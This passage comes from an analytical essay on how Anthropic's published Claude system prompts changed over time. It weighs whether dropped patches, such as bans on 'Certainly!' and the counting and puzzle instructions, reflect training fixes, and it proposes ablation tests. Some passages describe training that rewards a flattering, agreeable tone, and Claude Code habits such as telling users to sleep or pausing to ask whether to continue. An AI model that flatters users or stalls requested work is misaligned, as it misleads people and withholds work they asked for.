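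The October patch is the best evidence for reader fatigue. As far as the archive shows, the model hadn't changed since July, but its users had read three more months of its prose. However, the fault could also have been there from the start, and complaints, testing and rewriting could have delayed the patch by three months. Anthropic had also released Opus 5.5 by then, so it may have written the paragraph for newer models and copied it to Opus 5. It seems to have done the same with the patches in Haiku 3.5's second prompt.

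The content of the bans points more clearly to training. Most of the phrases banned up to September 2026 make Claude sound either agreeable ("Certainly!", "Great!" and praise for the question) or sincere ("I aim to be direct", "honestly" and "genuinely"). Raters have reason to like either quality when they judge a single answer. If people had only tired of frequent phrases, the banned ones should be a random mixture that includes dull connectives such as "however" and "for example". The devices in the October patch fit the pattern less well, though several make an ordinary point sound more insightful, which raters might also reward.

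The most plausible account combines both explanations. Training rewards a tone, which makes certain phrases common, and people then notice the most common ones and object. When Anthropic bans those phrases or trains them away, the model can express the same tone in other words, which would explain why claims of honesty have appeared in three different wordings in two years. A lasting fix would have to change what training rewards, for instance by having raters compare large batches of a model's replies, where they would see the repetition that irritates users.

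## What the date an instruction was dropped can show

For each of the seven instructions, the table lists the first and last published prompts that contain it. It leaves out the Haiku 3.5 prompts because their dates are unreliable.

| Instruction | First published | Last published | What else changed at the removal | Do later tests show the fault gone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | Sonnet 3.5, July 12, 2024 | Sonnet 3.5, November 22, 2024 | New model with extended thinking | Mostly, judging by other companies' models |
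| Number items when counting | Sonnet 3.5, October 22, 2024 | Sonnet 3.7, February 24, 2025 | New models; many other lines dropped | No direct test |
| Quote a puzzle's conditions | Sonnet 3.5, October 22, 2024 | Sonnet 3.7, February 24, 2025 | New models; many other lines dropped | No, at least in brief answers |
| Warn about invented facts and citations | Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.5, July 12, 2024 | Sonnet 3.7, February 24, 2025 | The same, two months after web search arrived | No |
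| Say that Claude can't open links | Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.5, July 12, 2024 | Sonnet 3.5, November 22, 2024 | New model, 24 days before web search | No direct test, but tools now open many links |
| State who won the 2024 election | Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, May 22, 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | Newer training data | No direct test |
| Avoid "Certainly!" | Sonnet 3.5, July 12, 2024 | Sonnet 3.5, September 9, 2024 | New model snapshot | Askell says so, but similar phrases followed |

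A line could stay in use long after the last date in its row. Anyone who kept using Sonnet 3.7 after Claude 4 came out presumably still got the Sonnet 3.7 prompt.

The date an instruction was dropped cannot by itself show whether training had made it unnecessary. Each of the seven instructions first disappeared from the opening prompt of a new model or snapshot. Readers of the archive often infer that Anthropic had trained the new model not to have the fault the instruction patched, and the dates fit, because only a new snapshot has new weights. But Anthropic also tends to rewrite its prompt for a new release, so lines dropped for some other reason would disappear on the same dates.

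### Breunig's comparison of the Sonnet 3.7 and Claude 4 prompts

Breunig (2025), in *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities*, made the best case for inferring that an instruction was dropped because training had fixed the weakness. In early May 2025, Breunig guessed that the odd instructions in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt were temporary and that a more robust fix would follow. Claude 4 came out two weeks later without them. Breunig asked the new model how many r's there are in "strawberry", and it answered correctly. He concluded that reinforcement learning had "almost certainly" dealt with the faults.

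Claude 4's prompt also contained a new patch, the ban on opening with praise. Breunig linked it to the flattering GPT-4o update about a month earlier, which had come too late for Anthropic to train Claude 4 against the same fault. If he was right, Anthropic handles faults that surface late by adding instructions to the prompt until the next round of training can deal with them. Anthropic left the ban out of Sonnet 4.5's first prompt that September, which fits this explanation.

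Breunig's comparison also covers the tool instructions that Anthropic doesn't publish, because it used leaked copies of the full prompts. If Anthropic had moved the counting line into those instructions, it should have turned up there.

He overstated the case, though, when he said *all* the old patches were gone. In May he had counted the note on the 2024 election among them, and Anthropic kept that note for Claude 4. Claude 4's reliable knowledge ended 11 days into Trump's second term, so training had probably not fully fixed the fault the note patched. This exception supports his argument, because it looks as if someone was choosing which lines the new model still needed.

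The weakest part is the test of the model, because Breunig reported the result of only one famous question about counting. He based his conclusion about puzzles and citations entirely on the missing lines, so it isn't independent evidence of why they were missing.

By September 2026, Breunig was more cautious about deletions. The Fable 5 prompt had told Claude not to thank people merely for reaching out and not to ask them to keep talking, because Anthropic didn't want them to rely on Claude too much. Anthropic dropped these rules for Fable 5.1. Breunig wanted to see the data behind the decision. He thought the reason might be, at best, that the rules had made conversations end too abruptly or, at worst, that they had made people use Claude less. He didn't suggest that the model had learned to behave this way without being told.

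The November 2026 prompt for Opus 5 lacks these rules too, but Anthropic still tells that model not to ask users to stay once they are ready to end a chat. If Fable 5.1 has the same sentence, some of the deleted text may have been redundant.

### Other explanations and what they predict

Training is one of at least six reasons a line might disappear. The reason affects how we should expect the new model to behave without the line, and what other evidence an outsider should be able to find.

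| Explanation | Errors by the new model without the line | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Training closed the gap | Few, even with tools off | Anthropic keeps the line for older models |
| A tool took over | Few with the tool on, many with it off | The tool arrives at about the same time |
| The text moved to an unpublished block | Few in the apps, many with only the published prompt | The line turns up in a leaked prompt |
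| Anthropic rewrote the whole prompt | Few or many | Unrelated lines disappear on the same day |
| The remedy annoyed users | Possibly many | A milder or opposite instruction appears |
| The removal was a mistake | Many | Anthropic restores the line |

Web search is the best candidate for a tool that replaced a patch. According to Breunig, Anthropic told Sonnet 3.7 to answer most questions from its own knowledge and only offer to search, but told Claude 4 to search immediately when a topic was time-sensitive. The restriction on naming papers disappeared between the same two prompts. But search can't explain why the puzzle line was dropped, because Claude would mostly find the standard solution if it looked up an altered riddle.

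Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) reported that the company had cut more than 80% of the system prompt for its programming assistant, Claude Code, for its newest models. Anthropic moved some of that text elsewhere. It put the instructions for verification and code review into skills, which are sets of instructions that Claude loads when a task calls for them, and moved advice on using each tool into that tool's description. Anyone who compared only the main prompts would have counted all of this as deleted.

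An instruction that patches a weakness can also apply too broadly. In an interview published as *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026), Cat Wu of Anthropic said that Claude Code's prompt had told Claude always to verify changes to the part of a program that users see. That makes sense for a redesigned page but wastes time when someone only wants one piece of text replaced. The team had found several instructions that were right about 90% of the time, and it softened this one.

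An instruction like this may be worth having for one model and not for the next, even if the fault never disappears. Suppose that 100 users ask Claude to count something, and that the counting line makes every reply longer. The line prevents 25 errors with the old model but only five with the new one. Anthropic could reasonably keep the line for the old model and drop it for the new one to shorten replies, knowing that five users would now get a wrong answer. The removal would show that the fault had become less common, not that training had eliminated it.

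Dropped text sometimes comes back. In November 2024, Anthropic told Sonnet 3.5 to write lists inside sentences, "like 'some things include: x, y, and z'". That instruction is missing from the Sonnet 3.7 prompt but appears word for word in the Sonnet 4 prompt. Similarly, a passage on "authentic conversation" was in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt but not in Sonnet 4's, and a nearly identical passage was in the Opus 5 prompt by October 30, 2026.

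If a dropped line returns in a later model's prompt, removing it wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the new model may have developed the fault afresh. A return in the same model's prompt is better evidence of a mistake, since the weights presumably haven't changed. The archive has one possible example. The rule against confirming or denying events after Claude's knowledge cutoff was missing from Sonnet 4.5's prompt in September 2025 and present again that November. But the September prompt included an instruction to search, and the November prompt was written for chats without search, so Anthropic may have switched to publishing a different version.

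### Three patches that disappeared together

The explanations are hardest to tell apart for the counting line, the puzzle line and the warnings about invented facts and citations. All of them were in the prompt of February 24, 2025, and none was in the next model's prompt 87 days later.

The dropped patches were part of a much larger cut. Roughly 18 of the 47 paragraphs in the Sonnet 3.7 prompt have no counterpart in the first Sonnet 4 prompt Anthropic published. About five of the 18 patched weaknesses in Claude's answers, if the advice against hackneyed poetry counts. The others included instructions to recommend a single option instead of several, to suggest a professional for legal or medical questions, and not to write graphic sexual or violent stories. It is very unlikely that a single round of training made all 18 unnecessary.

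Anthropic kept the passages on users' wellbeing, the thumbs-down button and how to write good prompts almost unchanged. Breunig could describe the two prompts as nearly identical despite such a large cut because he was comparing the full versions, which consist mostly of tool instructions. Most of the deletions were in the much shorter core prompt.

How much we can learn from the date an instruction was dropped depends on how Anthropic chose which instructions to delete. As an invented example, suppose there was a 50% chance beforehand that training had fixed the counting fault.

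| | Anthropic tested each line | Anthropic cut lines in bulk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of dropping the line if the fault was fixed | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of dropping the line if the fault remained | 10% | 60% |
| Chance that the fault was fixed, given the removal | 90% | 60% |

In the first column, a removal is nine times as likely if the fault was fixed as if it wasn't, so seeing the removal raises the chance of a fix from 50% to 90%. In the second, it is only 1.5 times as likely, so the chance rises to 60%. The removal of the other lines doesn't add much in that case, because one decision to shorten the prompt could have removed them all.

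Later results favor the second column. Claude models released after May 2025 still got altered riddles wrong when they had to answer briefly, and they still invented facts. So both faults persisted in some form after the instructions to patch them were dropped. Nobody has published an equivalent test for counting.

Even a company with full records can struggle to separate the effects of overlapping changes. Between March 4 and April 16, 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that each affected different users at different times. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another contained a bug that made Claude forget its earlier thinking, and the third was the limit on the length of replies. Together they looked like a general but inconsistent decline, which Anthropic couldn't at first reproduce in its own tests. The Claude 4 release brought new weights, a shorter core prompt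 and new instructions about search on the same day, and outsiders had no internal tests to separate their effects.

### A prompt with the wrong date

The archive's dates are sometimes wrong. It lists the Haiku 3.5 prompt for chats with images under "Oct 22, 2024", but the text mentions Sonnet 3.7, so the heading is at least four months too early. That error is longer than the 87 days between the Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 prompts.

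Sorting the archive by its headings gives the wrong history of the puzzle patch. It makes the strict version, which has Claude quote every premise word for word, seem to have appeared on the same day as the looser version it later replaced. It also makes the restriction on naming papers seem as old as Haiku 3.5, although Sonnet's prompts didn't have it until February.

The error may also affect the last dates. The same Haiku prompt still had the counting line, though its web addresses suggest that Anthropic edited it after August 2025, at least three months after leaving the line out for Claude 4.

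That could mean Anthropic kept the patch for an older model that still needed it, as the training explanation predicts. It could equally mean someone replaced the web addresses in every old prompt and ignored the rest. Either way, the last published appearance of the counting and puzzle lines may be more than six months later than the table at the start of this section suggests.

### A test with four conditions

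A direct test would compare the old model with the new one, each with and without the instruction. A developer can run it through the API, where Anthropic's own chat prompt doesn't apply and the developer controls the instructions. The archive provides both models' API names and the prompts, so the developer can paste in the whole text and delete one line. This is better than testing the line alone, because other instructions can interfere with it. For example, an instruction to number every letter conflicts with one to give the shortest possible answer.

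The table shows four possible results for a counting test. All the error rates are invented.

| Result | Old model without the line | Old model with it | New model without the line | New model with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap has closed | 30% | 5% | 4% | 3% |
| The gap is still open | 30% | 5% | 28% | 5% |
| The line has stopped working | 30% | 5% | 28% | 27% |
| The line now does harm | 30% | 5% | 4% | 9% |

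In the first row, the line cuts errors by 25 points on the old model but by only one on the new model. Training now prevents nearly all the errors the line used to prevent, so Anthropic can delete it with little effect. In the second row, the line still cuts errors by 23 points on the new model. If Anthropic deletes it, most of the old errors will return unless a tool prevents them.

In both the first and third rows, the line improves the new model's results by only one point, so a company that measured only this benefit would delete the line in both cases. But in the third row, the new model still gets more than a quarter of the questions wrong, so the fault remains. The company can tell whether the fault is gone by checking the new model's error rate *without* the line. In the last row, the fault is almost gone and the line causes errors of its own, which might happen if the new model followed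 it too literally.

Yan and colleagues' tests of altered puzzles happened to have this design, but with a different instruction, which told the models to read the problems literally. It helped Sonnet 3.7 slightly more than Sonnet 3.5, so by that measure the gap had not narrowed from Sonnet 3.5 to Sonnet 3.7.

### How many questions the test would need

A hundred questions are enough to tell the first row from the second. If the new model makes 4 errors in 100 questions without the line, the 95% confidence interval for its true error rate is about 1.6% to 9.8%. If it makes 28, the interval is about 20% to 38%, well above the first.

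It takes far more to establish whether the line still helps a little. If each condition has its own questions, the number needed per condition is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates without and with the line. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For a fall from 4% to 3%, the sum in brackets is 0.0384 + 0.0291 = 0.0675 and the squared difference is 0.0001, so the test would need about 5,300 questions per condition. For a fall from 28% to 5%, it would need fewer than 40.

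Using the same questions in both conditions helps a great deal. Suppose the new model answers 1,000 questions twice, once without the line and once with it:

- It gets 25 questions wrong both times.
- It gets 15 wrong only without the line.
- It gets 5 wrong only with the line.

The error rates are again 4% and 3%. Only the last 20 questions carry information about the difference, and the 95% interval for the line's benefit is about 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the interval would be about −0.6 to 2.6 points, so the line could be slightly harmful.

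The tester should decide in advance how small the benefit must be for the gap to count as closed. If the limit is two points, the paired result just meets it and the unpaired one doesn't. Without a limit, the tester could mistake a small test that found no significant difference for proof that the line had become useless, when the test might only have been too small to detect a benefit.

A tester learns less from repeating a question than from asking a new one, because a model that misspells a word once is likely to misspell it again. Suppose a tester asks about 100 words ten times each, and the correlation between attempts at the same word is 0.5. The 1,000 answers then give as much information as 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 182, independent ones. The words also have to be varied, or the test will measure how well the model knows a particular list.

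Outsiders can no longer complete the table for Sonnet 3.7 because Anthropic has withdrawn the model from the API. They could still test a newer model with and without the counting line. That would show whether the fault remains, but not how much the line helped the model Anthropic wrote it for.

### What Anthropic has tested and explained

Anthropic itself runs tests of this kind, called ablations, in which researchers remove one part of a system to see what changes. It has published a few results.

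In its report on Opus 5, Anthropic compared the model in claude.ai, where it has a system prompt, with the model on the API without one. The safety instructions in the prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests, both in single messages and in longer conversations. This comparison corresponds to the right-hand half of the four-way table, except that Anthropic removed the entire prompt, so it doesn't show which sentences made the difference.

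The clearest published example for a single line is the limit on reply length in Claude Code, which Anthropic deleted four days after adding it. The company said the line had hurt coding "in combination with other prompt changes", so the same line might have been harmless in another prompt. Anthropic did no retraining in those four days, so an outsider who saw only the two dates and assumed that training had fixed the weakness would have been wrong.

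The large cut of July 2026 is better evidence that newer models need fewer instructions. Anthropic removed more than 80% of the prompt and found "no measurable loss" on its coding evaluations. Wu told Willison that only the most advanced models get the short prompt, while older ones keep the full version. This is what the training explanation predicts. If Anthropic had just wanted to save space or grown tired of the old wording, it could have shortened the prompt for every model.

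Still, the published result covers only coding, and Anthropic's tests at first missed the damage from the limit on reply length. Wu told Willison that the team didn't have "complete confidence" that a change to the prompt improved the product. The team mainly tries to avoid making performance worse. It is also building tests for Claude's habits that users complain about, such as telling people to go to sleep or stopping after two of five parts to ask whether to continue.

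Anthropic gave several reasons for the same cut, including that newer models have better judgment. In the old prompt, it had told Claude to write no comments in code by default, because older models' comments were often wrong. Anthropic knew this was bad advice for some complicated programs but accepted that drawback. It now tells Claude to match the surrounding code.

Other deletions had less to do with any fault in the model. Transcripts showed that Claude could receive conflicting instructions about documentation within one request. The old prompt also repeated instructions because earlier models sometimes needed to see them twice. Shihipar told Willison that examples had started to limit Claude, because it was more creative than the ones Anthropic gave it.

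According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Shihipar has also said that early prompts were short and full of examples and prohibitions, grew as models became better at understanding them, and are now shrinking again. Anthropic can therefore drop a line because it has changed how it writes prompts in general, whether or not the fault the line addressed has been fixed.

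All these explanations concern Claude Code. Anthropic has publicly explained the removal of only one of the seven patches in the chat apps, the ban on "Certainly!". Askell attributed that removal to training. In April 2026, Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. The promise didn't cover the chat apps' prompts.
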